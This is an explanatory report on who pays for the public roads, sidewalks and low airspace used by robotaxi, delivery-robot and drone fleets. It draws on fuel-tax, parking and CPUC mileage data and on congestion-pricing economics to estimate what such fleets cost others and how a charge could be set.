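# Who Pays for the Roads, Sidewalks and Airspace That Robotaxis, Delivery Robots and Drones Use

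## How roads, sidewalks and low airspace are paid for

Private companies run fleets of robotaxis, sidewalk delivery robots and delivery drones through public space. Governments build and police the streets, and property owners and cities share the upkeep of sidewalks. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manages the airspace and runs air traffic control. Legislatures decided how to pay for all this long before these fleets existed. They attached the charges to gasoline, parking spaces, license plates and airline tickets, and the new fleets use few of these.

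### The three machines

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Passengers order it through a phone app, and between trips it waits, recharges or drives without passengers. The company that runs the fleet, called the operator, would receive any bill for road use. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, mentions a reported goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. In California alone, Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, and drove 33.3 million miles from July through September, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of the state regulator's data in *Waymo's California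 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Tesla is growing fastest in Texas. The state's register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Tesla cars and 1,321 Waymo cars in mid-November, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). About half of the Teslas were Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. A car can be registered before it starts carrying passengers, so the register overstates the working fleet by an unknown amount. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas in early December and were due to start in Miami on December 10. The counts for two other operators are older. Amazon's Zoox had roughly 50 vehicles in late 2025, and the Chinese company Baidu told investors in May 2025 that its Apollo Go service had more than 1,000.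 Both fleets have probably grown since.

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled machine, about the size of a large cooler, that carries meals and groceries from a shop to a customer's door. Many state laws call it a personal delivery device. Serve Robotics (2026) says it has deployed more than 2,000 robots across the United States, but only 792 were making deliveries on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, including robots that work inside hospitals. Advertising on the robots brought in nearly half of Serve's food-delivery revenue. Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, reports that Coco, a Los Angeles company, runs roughly 1,000 robots in four American cities and two Finnish ones. In February Coco Robotics (2026) announced a goal of "thousands" by the end of the year. Coco's newest model can also use bike lanes and roads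 where the law allows, at up to 13 miles an hour, according to Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*.

A delivery drone is a small electric aircraft that flies a package of a few pounds from a store to a house and usually lowers it on a line. Wing, another Alphabet company, and Zipline, which began by flying blood to clinics in Rwanda, both deliver for Walmart. According to a company statement in sUAS News' *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026), Wing had completed well over a million deliveries by June 2026, and it aims to serve more than 270 Walmart locations by 2027. In October, more than 3 million customers could already order from the Wing network (Compton, 2026, *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities*). In November, Walmart and Zipline agreed on a multi-year deal for 300 new sites (Ohlemeier,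 2026, *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation*), which more than doubles the number of drone sites Walmart had planned (Silberstein, 2026, *Walmart more than doubles planned drone delivery sites*). It is hard to estimate the size of the drone fleets because the companies publicize sites, customers and deliveries more readily than numbers of aircraft.

### Streets

Federal, state and local governments all regulate and pay for American roads. The federal government traditionally sets vehicle safety standards, states license drivers and local governments regulate how people use the street, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. Congress taxes gasoline at 18.4 cents a gallon, a rate it set in 1993, and puts the proceeds into the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for grants to states for highways and transit. States add their own fuel taxes and yearly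 registration fees, spend most of the money on state highways and pass some to local governments. California's gas tax, at 71 cents a gallon, is the highest in the country and covers about 80 percent of the state's road maintenance, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that cites a local television station for the second figure.

Cities and counties own about three quarters of the country's public road miles, and they rely much more on property taxes, sales taxes and other general revenue. They also collect money from parking meters, permits, fines and taxes on garages. Drivers therefore pay part of the cost of city streets as users, while all residents, including those who do not drive, contribute through general taxes.

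The gasoline tax works as a rough charge per mile, since a driver who covers twice the distance burns about twice the fuel. In California, state and federal taxes total 89.4 cents a gallon, so the driver of an SUV that gets 22 miles to the gallon pays about 4 cents a mile. Gasoline drivers still do not pay the full cost of the roads. Since 2008, Congress has been moving general tax money into the Highway Trust Fund because fuel taxes no longer cover what the fund spends. Charging robotaxis the same as other drivers would therefore not cover their full share of road costs either.

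Robotaxis mostly avoid the two charges that depend most on use, fuel taxes and street parking fees. All the major American operators run fully electric fleets, so they buy no gasoline. They also seldom pay to park on the street, because a car with no driver can keep moving until the next order comes in. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* makes both points, and estimates that in California in 2025 Waymo avoided over $2.7 million in fuel taxes and $17 million to $27 million in parking charges. Households with electric cars also avoid the fuel tax, but they drive far fewer miles and need somewhere to park.

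Operators do pay the ordinary registration fee, since their cars carry license plates, and about forty states add a yearly fee for electric vehicles to make up for the lost fuel tax. Texas charges $200 a year on renewal. If Tesla paid that on all 1,507 registered Texas cars, the state would collect about $300,000 a year. California's fee began in 2020 at $100 and rises with inflation.

These fees suit a family car better than a robotaxi because they stay the same however far the car goes. The Eno Center for Transportation calculates that the average Waymo car in California drove 46,675 miles in 2025, about four times as far as the state's average driver. (This assumes that all 1,429 cars were in service; if some were idle, the rest drove more.) At that mileage, a $100 fee comes to about a fifth of a cent a mile, compared with 4 cents for the SUV. A highway bill in the US House of Representatives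 would add a national yearly fee on electric vehicles, and the Eno article objects to it for the same reason.

Oregon will charge owners of existing electric cars 2.3 cents a mile from July 2027, and owners of new ones from January 2028. Owners who do not want the state to track their mileage can instead pay a flat $340 a year, the Institute for Energy Research reports. The two options cost the same at just under 14,800 miles a year. A robotaxi that drove 46,675 miles in a year would owe about $1,070 by the mile, so an operator with access to the flat option would save more than two thirds by choosing it. Offering a flat alternative to a mileage charge can therefore undercharge the cars that use the road most.

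### Sidewalks

Sidewalks have no equivalent of the gasoline tax. Developers often build them alongside new housing or shops, and responsibility for upkeep then varies by city. Many American cities require the owner of the adjoining property to repair broken slabs, even though the sidewalk usually lies within the public right-of-way, the strip of land that also holds the street and curb. Other cities make the repairs themselves using general revenue, or split the cost with the owner. The owner or occupant usually has to clear snow. Walking around New York after a blizzard, Jones found paths blocked by snow that neighboring businesses and residents were supposed to shovel, and noted that a wheeled robot could not climb the piles.

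Cities generally pay for curb cuts, the short ramps between sidewalk and road, which federal disability law requires when they build or rebuild a street. Robots need the ramps as much as wheelchair users do. In the Abbot Kinney area of Venice, in Los Angeles, old sidewalks had 14-inch curbs and missing ramps. Coco used its robots' maps to pick out three places where new curb cuts would connect the whole neighborhood, and Los Angeles installed them, according to Gioino's interview with the company's chief executive. The city had lacked this information, and the new ramps helped both the robots and people in wheelchairs.

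Delivery robot operators pay no vehicle tax for using the sidewalk. State laws on personal delivery devices generally don't classify the robots as motor vehicles, so the robots carry no license plates and their operators owe no registration or electric-vehicle fees. The robots run on batteries, so operators buy no taxed fuel for them. Some cities charge for permits. Others are looking at ways to raise money or collect data from the robots and use it to improve sidewalks, as Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes.

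### Low airspace

Air travelers pay for most of American air traffic control. Congress taxes domestic tickets at 7.5 percent, or $15 on a $200 fare, plus a few dollars for each leg of the trip. It also taxes air freight and aviation fuel. The money goes into the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which supplies most of the FAA's budget, and general taxes supply the rest. Many other countries bill airlines directly for navigation, based on the aircraft's weight and the distance it flies.

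A delivery drone has no passengers and burns no fuel, so two of the three taxes don't apply. The freight tax could in principle apply, since someone may be paying to move goods by air. But section 4281 of the federal tax code exempts aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less unless they fly "an established line", and a drone that flies from a store to whichever house has just ordered is not obviously doing that. That leaves small charges such as the drone registration fee, which the FAA set at $5 when it opened registration in 2015.

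Drones mostly fly below 400 feet, where controllers do little to keep aircraft apart. The ticket tax finances radar and towers that exist mainly for larger aircraft flying higher, so drones are not necessarily using the air traffic system without paying their share. Separate digital services, known together as drone traffic management, are taking on the job of keeping aircraft apart at low altitude, and they need their own funding.

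### Externalities, fees and taxes

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity creates for people who are not involved in it. A loud party, for example, can keep the family next door awake. The curb cuts in Venice are an example of a beneficial externality.

Marginal external cost is narrower, covering only the cost that one more mile, trip or flight imposes on everyone except whoever makes it. A driver who joins a line of cars at a bridge might make each of the 200 drivers behind wait two seconds longer. That adds up to 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, and none of that delay falls on the newcomer. At three in the morning, the same trip would delay no one. Economists who design road charges look at the effect of one more trip because an average over the whole day would hide this difference.

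A user fee is a charge people pay to use a particular service, such as admission to a city swimming pool. A tax is a compulsory payment that does not entitle the payer to a particular service in return. For example, the sales tax on a pair of shoes may help pay for a school, whether or not the buyer has children. The gasoline tax resembles both. It is legally a tax, but people pay more as they drive more, much as they would with a toll.

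A cost-recovery fee covers only what the government spends on an activity. If a city spends $150 on an inspector's time for a new porch and charges the homeowner $150 for the permit, it recovers its cost. The fee doesn't cover losses to anyone else. If the construction truck blocks the street for a morning, the city's accounts don't include the time that drivers lose. Similarly, a robotaxi company could repay every dollar a city spends on the company's cars and still leave other road users worse off.

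### Who causes, who pays and who loses

People arguing about these fleets often confuse three questions: who causes a cost, who is billed for it, and who ends up paying it. In the case of the federal gasoline tax, motorists wear down the road, but the government collects the tax from a fuel company, generally when the gasoline leaves a storage terminal. The company then raises its price, so motorists end up paying most of the tax.

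It can be hard to say who is responsible for the delay a robotaxi causes. Suppose an empty car slows a bus at rush hour. The operator sent it there, but did so because customers expect a car within minutes and because the city charges for parking but not for circling. Deciding whom to bill is easier, since the operator already has a record of every mile. Who ultimately pays depends on how much of the charge the operator can add to fares, and a city council cannot settle that by billing the operator.

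The Eno Center for Transportation article claims in its subtitle that "the Public is Picking up the Tab", but its dollar figures don't measure whether the public ends up poorer. They estimate what Waymo would have paid if its cars had burned gasoline and parked downtown. They leave out the wear and delay that the cars caused, which could amount to less than those payments or a good deal more.

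## Measuring a robotaxi fleet's use of the road and what it costs

An operator knows where each of its cars went, how far it drove and whether anyone was inside. State law determines how much of this data a government sees, and the fullest public figures come from California. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to carry passengers, requires every robotaxi operator to report each quarter. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists the required data and links to the reports. For April through June 2026, only Waymo reported under the program for paid service. Waymo, Nuro, Tensor, WeRide and Zoox reported under the pilot program, which began as a way to test rides without fares. Tesla did not report under either program.

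### Vehicles

California's public reports do not include even the number of cars, which should be the easiest figure to find. The commission does not publish a list of active cars, although Texas does, and Waymo has redacted parts of its filings as confidential. Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting* (2026), an independent tracker, found identifiers for only 134 vehicles in four operators' filings, although Waymo alone had 1,429 cars in the state in August 2025.

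A city needs a count of cars to enforce a fleet cap or charge a yearly fee. But the count measures road use poorly, because a car that sits in the depot all day counts as much as one that drives 150 miles.

### Miles with and without passengers

CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides a robotaxi's time in service into three periods. In Period 1 the car is available and waiting for a request, in Period 2 it is driving to a passenger who has booked it, and in Period 3 the passenger is aboard. The miles driven in Periods 1 and 2 are the empty miles. Waymo redacts much of its trip-by-trip data, but the monthly totals for each period are public.

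Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026), added up those totals from August 2023, when Waymo's full-time commercial service began, through December 2025. In that time Waymo's California cars completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, and they carried a passenger for about 54 percent of those miles. The share was 36 percent in the first month, rose as the service grew, and settled between 55 and 57 percent from mid-2025.

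As the fleet grew, the nearest car was usually closer to the customer, so Period 2 miles slowly shrank as a share of the total. Period 1 miles went up and down with no clear trend. An analysis by the Driverless Digest, summarized in The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*, also found that much of the remaining empty driving came from cars waiting for a trip. In an interview for Streetsblog SF's *Why, Robot* (2026), Abdelhalim attributes this to robotaxis starting from a depot and having to drive out to where the customers are. Uber and Lyft drivers start from their homes, which are already scattered around the city.

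Abdelhalim's 54 percent is a share of miles, although Streetsblog SF's headline and Abdelhalim's own article for the Eno Center for Transportation described it as a share of time. The share of time spent carrying passengers is probably lower, since a car can wait without moving. At the end of 2025, a Waymo drove about 2.8 empty miles for each trip, which implies that the trip was about 3.6 miles. At an assumed speed of 15 miles an hour, that takes 14 minutes. Abdelhalim found that cars waited about 18 minutes between passengers, so a car would be carrying someone for 14 minutes out of every 32, or 44 percent of the time. This difference is why an official should not use a share of time to set a mileage charge, or a share of miles to set a charge based on time.

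The 45 percent of miles driven empty compares with about 40 percent for ordinary ride-hailing, according to Arielle Fleisher, who works on policy at Waymo, in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026). Researchers at Hunter College, working with the advocacy group Open Plans, calculated that Waymo drives 1.71 miles in total for each mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York (Open Plans, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*). At those rates, replacing New York's ride-hailing cars with Waymo's would add nearly 15 percent more driving for the same trips. Fleisher objects that New York is much denser than California, so a robotaxi there would have a shorter drive to its next customer. Her objection is reasonable, but it can't be tested with California's mileage data.

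### Waiting time

Operators also report how long each car waits between the end of one passenger trip and the start of the next. The 18-minute figure comes from these reports, and the average over the whole period was 28.6 minutes. In 2025, Waymo's California cars waited a total of 3.5 million hours, or about 6.7 hours per car per day if all 1,429 were working.

The total does not show where the cars were, and it may include time spent charging, which the definition does not exclude. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) estimates that continuous driving could drain the Jaguar electric car Waymo uses in about six hours, and that fast charging to 80 percent takes about an hour. A car might therefore return to the depot several times a day.

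Abdelhalim wrote in the Eno article that, as far as public information shows, none of the waiting took place in designated parking spaces, and described empty robotaxis "endlessly circling" San Francisco. The Hunter researchers estimate that Waymo's cars were parked for 58 percent of their waiting time in California. Waymo's mileage supports their estimate. Its cars drove about 30 million empty miles in the state in 2025, but would have driven 35 million if they had kept moving at even 10 miles an hour for all 3.5 million hours of waiting. With the cars parked 58 percent of the time, they would have driven the 30 million miles in about 1.5 million hours, at an average of 20 miles an hour, which is plausible for a city. Cars can park outside marked or metered spaces, so Abdelhalim could be right about designated spaces and still be misleading in suggesting that the cars never stop.

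### Stops at the curb

A robotaxi uses the curb when it picks someone up, drops someone off or waits for its next trip. California's reports mostly cover the stops that go wrong. Operators already had to count pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb before the CPUC's 2024 decision, which replaced quarterly counts of incidents with a separate record of each one, including its time and place.

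The commission also began collecting data on "stoppage events", when a car stops and cannot continue without outside help. If the stop lasts two minutes or more, the operator must report whether the car was blocking a bike lane, a crosswalk, a bus or a fire station, among other things. Stops of 30 seconds or more go into monthly totals for the fleet. San Francisco's transportation agencies had asked for monthly reports and for records of earlier unplanned stops. The operators wanted to report no more than once a quarter, and the commission agreed to that.

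A city that wanted to charge for curb space would need data other than incident reports, because a robotaxi that waits legally outside a restaurant for 20 minutes has not caused an incident. The city could use two data standards. The Mobility Data Specification is a common format in which fleets can send cities the status, location and routes of their vehicles. The Curb Data Specification covers where curb spaces are, what rules apply to them and how long vehicles occupy them. Cities and transportation companies developed both standards, which leave out personally identifiable information, and the Open Mobility Foundation, a nonprofit, offers them free. The standards only set the format of the data, so the city would still need a law, a permit or an agreement that requires the operator to send it.

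### What a city can do without a right to data

Many cities cannot require data from robotaxi companies because their state has kept the power to regulate robotaxis for itself. In *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) advises these cities to ask for data anyway. It says they should request at least a map of the service area, the number of cars, the miles driven with and without passengers, a list of incidents, and where trips begin and end. NACTO expects companies to refuse most of this unless they have to provide it.

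Cities can still collect some evidence themselves. NACTO suggests logging complaints to 311 lines, counting robotaxis in video footage and adding a robotaxi checkbox to police crash forms. A camera can show how many robotaxis pass a corner in an hour and perhaps how many are empty, but not how far they drive in a year. Complaints overrepresent dramatic incidents and neighborhoods where people are used to complaining.

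Cities have more leverage through land use, which they generally control. Operators need depots with chargers, so a city can ask for mileage data while deciding whether to approve one, when the operator has a reason to agree. This works best before the fleet is established.

### Putting a price on the miles and hours

In the August 2026 Eno article, Abdelhalim estimated the fuel taxes and parking charges for Waymo's 2025 driving and waiting. Applying the SUV driver's rate of about 4 cents a mile to 66.7 million miles gave $2.7 million in avoided fuel taxes. Applying downtown San Francisco and Los Angeles parking rates to all 3.5 million hours of waiting gave $17 million to $27 million. The parking total is roughly $5 to $8 per hour of waiting, or 25 to 40 cents for each mile driven.

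These totals depend on the fleet's miles and hours, so the assumption that the whole fleet was in service does not affect them. They would be the same if 1,000 cars had done all the driving.

The fuel tax figure leaves out California's yearly fee on electric cars. At the original rate of $100 a car, Waymo would have paid about $143,000, or 5 percent of the missing fuel tax. The choice of comparison car makes a bigger difference. Many ride-hailing drivers use hybrids that get 50 miles to the gallon, and they pay less than 2 cents a mile in fuel tax. Compared with those hybrids, Waymo's fleet avoided about $1.2 million in fuel tax.

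The parking figure is much less reliable because it applies parking prices to every hour of waiting, including the hours when cars were moving. A car driving around the block delays other traffic but takes up no parking space. If the Hunter estimate is right and the cars were parked 58 percent of the time, the same prices give $10 million to $16 million, or 15 to 23 cents a mile. Even that is probably too high, because some cars were in lots that Waymo pays for and others were on residential streets where anyone can park for free.

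Human ride-hailing drivers don't pay downtown parking rates between trips either. San Francisco's transportation authority found that they parked for an average of 10 minutes between customers, according to Fleisher, and few would have used a garage.

### Pavement wear, delay and curb space

The fuel tax pays for roads, and how much a robotaxi wears them down depends on the weight on each axle. Highway engineers estimate the damage with a rule of thumb from tests in Illinois around 1960, in which trucks drove around loops of pavement until it broke up. The damage from an axle rises with roughly the fourth power of the weight on it, so doubling the weight does about 16 times the damage.

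Waymo's Jaguar weighs nearly 6,000 pounds fully loaded, or about 3,000 pounds on each of its two axles. The standard truck axle in these calculations carries 18,000 pounds, six times as much. Six to the fourth power is 1,296, so the truck axle does about 1,300 times as much damage as one of the robotaxi's.

If each truck axle did a dollar's worth of damage per mile, which would be high for a well-built highway, the robotaxi's two axles would do about 0.15 cents' worth. City streets are often thinner than highways and wear out faster under the same load, but even at ten times the cost, the robotaxi would owe only 1.5 cents a mile. The rule is approximate, and weather damages pavement whether or not anyone drives on it, but trucks and buses still do nearly all the damage that comes from traffic.

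Delay costs far more than pavement wear. If people's time is worth $20 an hour, 0.15 cents pays for about a quarter of a second, so a robotaxi that holds up one other driver for one second over a mile costs more in lost time than in pavement wear. On a busy street, it can delay dozens of people. If it stops in a traffic lane to let a passenger out and 20 drivers behind it each lose 30 seconds, they lose ten minutes in total, worth more than $3.

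Official estimates for ordinary cars show a similar gap. In a 2000 update to its study of highway costs, the Federal Highway Administration estimated that a car on an urban interstate caused 0.1 cents of pavement damage and 7.7 cents of delay to other drivers per mile. Prices have nearly doubled since then. The delay figure is for urban highways and would be close to zero on an empty road at night, so it can't just be multiplied by Waymo's total mileage. Estimating delay would require mileage by street and hour, but the public data on Waymo gives it by month.

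Curb space, like road space at rush hour, is expensive because other people want it. At the downtown prices that Abdelhalim used, an hour in a parking space costs about as much as 3,000 miles of pavement wear. On a residential street with plenty of empty spaces, the hour might cost nobody anything. A charge that covered only repaving would therefore miss most of what a robotaxi costs a crowded city, while downtown rates would be far too high in many suburbs.

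### What ride-hailing did to traffic

Uber and Lyft are the closest precedent, since they also added many cars that spend part of the day driving without passengers. Erhardt and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in 2019, used data from the two companies' apps to locate their cars in San Francisco. Between 2010 and 2016, the time that drivers lost to congestion on weekdays rose by 62 percent. When the researchers modeled the city in 2016 without ride-hailing, but with the same growth in jobs and population, the increase was only 22 percent.

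Diao, Kong and Zhao (2021) found a much smaller effect when they compared American metropolitan areas before and after ride-hailing arrived. Congestion became 0.9 percent more intense and lasted 4.5 percent longer, while transit ridership fell by 8.9 percent. The two results are compatible because San Francisco was home to both companies and had unusually heavy use downtown, whereas the metropolitan averages include many suburbs where few people hailed a ride.

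Robotaxis are still a small part of the ride-hailing market. Waymo has about a tenth of the business in San Francisco and 5 percent in Los Angeles County, according to the transportation researcher Daniel Sperling, interviewed by Lorinc in *Robotaxis raise complex questions about safety, climate, and transit*. Robotaxis' effect on traffic depends on how their passengers would have traveled otherwise. A Waymo trip that replaces an Uber trip adds only the difference in empty miles between the two, while one that replaces a bus ride adds every mile the car drives.

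The Hunter report estimates that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles of driving a day in New York if the number of other taxi trips stayed the same, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Cars Mean Way More Traffic* (2026). The increase would be much smaller if the robotaxis replaced Uber and Lyft trips. California's reports don't include what riders would have done without a robotaxi, so a city that wants to know would have to survey passengers.

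### Crashes avoided

Operators argue that robotaxis also save the public money, mainly by crashing less. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by auto insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024 with human driving in the same places. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor collisions, which people often don't report, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

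IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4 percent higher. IIHS could not calculate rates for other operators because none disclosed their driverless mileage. According to Lorinc, Waymo has reported reductions of more than 90 percent in both reported-injury collisions and airbag deployments in its own research.

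These comparisons are per mile driven, and a robotaxi drives about 1.8 miles for every mile it carries a passenger. A robotaxi with a 68 percent lower crash rate would have about 43 percent fewer crashes than someone driving their own car over the same trip. The reduction is larger when the robotaxi replaces an Uber, which also drives empty miles. It could disappear when the robotaxi replaces a bus ride or a walk.

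Even a 43 percent reduction in crashes would be worth a good deal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the economic cost of crashes in 2019 at $340 billion, or about 10 cents for each mile Americans drove. With lost quality of life included, the total was about four times as high. If crash costs fell in line with the number of crashes, a robotaxi trip that replaced a private car trip would save about 4 cents a passenger mile on the narrower measure and 18 cents on the wider one. The 4 cents is about the same as the fuel tax on an SUV, and the 18 cents is in the same range as the figure for reduced parking. Only part of the benefit is a saving to the public, because some goes to passengers and Waymo through fewer injuries and lower repair bills.

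Most of that larger total comes from deaths and serious injuries, where the evidence is thinnest. A little more than one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 50 million miles are too few to show whether robotaxis prevent deaths. The Hunter researchers compared Waymo with New York's professional drivers instead of drivers in general. They found that Waymo had 67 percent fewer injury crashes but one and a half times the rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes. They caution that Waymo has not driven enough for a firm conclusion. They also compared Waymo's national record with driving in New York, where slow traffic makes severe crashes less likely. On the present evidence, a city can reasonably credit Waymo with preventing minor and moderate injuries, but it has no basis yet for giving other operators the same credit.

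### Parking freed

A commuter who takes a robotaxi downtown doesn't need a parking space there. In testimony to the House transportation committee, Larco cited a prediction that shared autonomous vehicles could cut the demand for parking by as much as 90 percent. That prediction is for a future in which many people share cars, but Waymo's passengers mostly ride alone or in pairs, and Abdelhalim found an average of 1.4 passengers per trip. Diao, Kong and Zhao found no significant change in car ownership after ride-hailing arrived, so cars left at home still needed somewhere to park.

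Waymo also wants its cars to park at the curb between trips, a practice it calls staging. It asked researchers at two University of California campuses to model the effect, and Fleisher reports that staging cut empty miles by more than 60 percent. Chris Kucera, a San Francisco transportation advocate, points out in Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) that Waymo funded the study, and that the study compared staging with a ban on waiting at the curb. San Francisco has no such ban, and robotaxis may already wait there if they follow the same parking rules and pay the same fees as everyone else. The 60 percent figure therefore mostly reflects the extra empty driving that would result if the city took that permission away.

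Fleisher also writes that a space used for staging could bring local businesses eight to ten times as many potential customer visits as one used only to store private cars. Kucera doubts this because an empty Waymo outside a shop may simply have taken the nearest free space, and its next passenger may be several blocks away. The owner of a parked car has at least some chance of being a customer.

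Kucera does not oppose staging but thinks operators should pay for the space. The Hunter researchers estimate that each 1 percent fall in the time robotaxis spend parked while waiting raises their empty miles by 1.5 percent. Unless the operator finds private parking or keeps its cars busier, a city that reduces the number of robotaxis at the curb will have more driving around empty, and vice versa.

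## Working out how much a fleet should pay

Mileage, waiting time and stops measure how much a fleet uses the street. To turn them into a charge, an official also needs a rule for what share of the fleet's cost to other people the operator should pay.

### Paying for the cost to others

In 1920, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou proposed the usual rule, that people whose activity harms others should pay a charge equal to its marginal external cost. Hall (2018), in *Dynamic Congestion Pricing*, gives the example of a driver who slows 900 others by one second each, a total of 15 minutes. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the toll should be $5. The driver will then make the trip only if it is worth at least $5 more than the fuel and time it takes.

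To write this as a formula, suppose that V trips use a street each hour and that delay costs each traveler c(V) dollars. Drivers already bear their own delay. One more trip raises everyone else's cost by c′(V), the slope of c, so the toll is

toll = V × c′(V)

If there are 1,000 trips and one more adds 0.2 cents of delay to each, the toll is $2.

The city has to base the toll on the traffic that will remain once people are paying it. Suppose the street had 1,250 trips an hour when it was free, and each extra trip still added 0.2 cents to the cost of every other trip, for an external cost of $2.50 a trip. If a $2 toll deters 250 trips, the external cost falls to $2, which matches the toll. If the city instead charged the $2.50 it measured before the toll, it would deter too many trips.

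The same rule applies to a stop at the curb. *Modeling the Curbside Congestion Effects of Ride-hailing Services for Morning Commute* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Boren Avenue in Seattle, where one more pickup or drop-off slowed traffic in the lanes studied by about 1 percent. A charge on miles alone would not account for that slowdown, since a robotaxi can drive a short distance and still stop where it holds up traffic.

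### Vickrey's queue

William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University, applied Pigou's rule to rush hour. In 1969 he described a road with a single bottleneck, such as a bridge, where commuters choose when to leave home.

Suppose 3,000 commuters each want to drive across a bridge at 9:00, but the bridge can carry only 3,000 cars an hour, so the rush lasts an hour. Each commuter's time in the queue costs $20 an hour, arriving early costs $10 an hour, and arriving late costs $30 an hour. Without a toll, commuters change their departure times until nobody can do better by leaving earlier or later. The first car crosses at 8:15 with no queue, and being 45 minutes early costs its driver $7.50. The last car crosses at 9:15, and being 15 minutes late also costs its driver $7.50. A driver who crosses at exactly 9:00 must bear the same $7.50 cost, which comes from spending 22.5 minutes in the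 queue.

The best toll starts at zero at 8:15, climbs to $7.50 at 9:00 and falls back to zero at 9:15. Drivers then have no reason to crowd toward 9:00, so no queue forms, and the bridge carries as many cars as before. Each driver is still $7.50 worse off than on an empty bridge, but the city collects $11,250 that used to be lost as waiting time.

A toll that changes every minute is hard on commuters. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) estimates how much a city loses by charging a flat toll instead, using models of the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland and the congestion zone in Manhattan. Under realistic conditions, a flat toll set to raise the most revenue left the total cost of travel at most 8 to 25 percent above the minimum. The gap widened when public transit was a poor alternative. The paper also cites Laih's earlier finding that, in the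 standard model, a toll with one price step removes half of the queuing that a perfect toll would remove, and a toll with four steps removes 80 percent.

Robotaxi operators could handle more detailed pricing than commuters can, because software already decides where each car goes next. A city could start with three or four time bands and add more if the traffic data justified it.

### When the toll pays for the road

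Pigou's toll isn't based on what the road cost to build. But in 1962 Herbert Mohring and Mitchell Harwitz found conditions under which the toll revenue exactly covers the cost of the road.

Let K be the road's capacity and r the cost of each unit of it. Suppose that the delay cost of a trip depends only on V/K, so doubling both traffic and capacity leaves delay unchanged. Pigou's toll is then

toll = (V/K) × c′(V/K)

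The road is the right size when one more unit of capacity saves travelers exactly what it costs:

r = (V/K)² × c′(V/K)

Multiplying both sides by K gives

r × K = V × (V/K) × c′(V/K) = V × toll

The left side is the cost of the road, and the right side is the toll revenue.

For example, suppose the delay cost of a trip is V/K dollars, so c′ is 1. There are 1,000 trips, and capacity costs $4 a unit. The best capacity satisfies (1,000/K)² = 4, which gives 500 units. The toll is 1,000/500, or $2 a trip. The city collects $2,000 in tolls, which is exactly what it spends on capacity.

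The result fails when a city can't buy capacity in small amounts. If a lane provides 400 units, one lane costs $1,600 and leaves $2,500 of delay, while two lanes cost $3,200 and leave $1,250. One lane is cheaper overall. The toll is $2.50, which gives the city a surplus of $900. A city that had already built two lanes should charge only $1.25, and would fall $1,950 short of their cost.

A city usually can't widen the streets in a built-up downtown. The right toll there may raise far more than the city spends on the street, because drivers are paying for scarce space. On a wide road that few people use, the right toll may raise much less than the city spends. So a city's street spending is a poor guide to what a robotaxi should pay on any one street.

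The result also holds only if every driver pays. If robotaxis made 20 of the 1,000 trips and nobody else paid, the $2 toll would raise $40 toward a $2,000 road.

### A fleet that delays its own cars

Pigou's formula assumes that all of the delay falls on strangers. An operator with many cars on the same street also delays itself. Its passengers arrive later, and each car completes fewer trips a day. If the operator has a share s of the traffic, it already bears that share of the delay, and the toll should cover only the rest:

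toll = (1 − s) × V × c′(V)

An operator with 40 percent of the traffic in the $2 example would pay $1.20 a trip, because the other 80 cents of delay falls on its own cars.

The formula comes from research on airports. *Airport congestion when carriers have market power* (Brueckner, 2002) showed that an airline with an airport to itself takes account of all the delay it causes and needs no toll. When several airlines compete, each counts only the delay to its own flights. *Airport Congestion Management* (Brueckner, 2016) explains that each airline's toll should cover the operating costs and lost passenger time that an extra flight causes the others. An airline with half the flights would therefore pay half the cost of the delay it causes, and an airline with only a few flights would pay nearly all of it.

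Joseph Daniel objected in 1995 that if the dominant airline canceled a flight at a busy hour, a smaller competitor would take the slot and the delay would return. Expecting this, the dominant airline would have no reason to cancel the flight. Daniel found that flights at Minneapolis–St. Paul, where Northwest was dominant, were too concentrated at peak times for Northwest to have been limiting its peak flights to reduce delay. On this view, every airline should pay the full toll.

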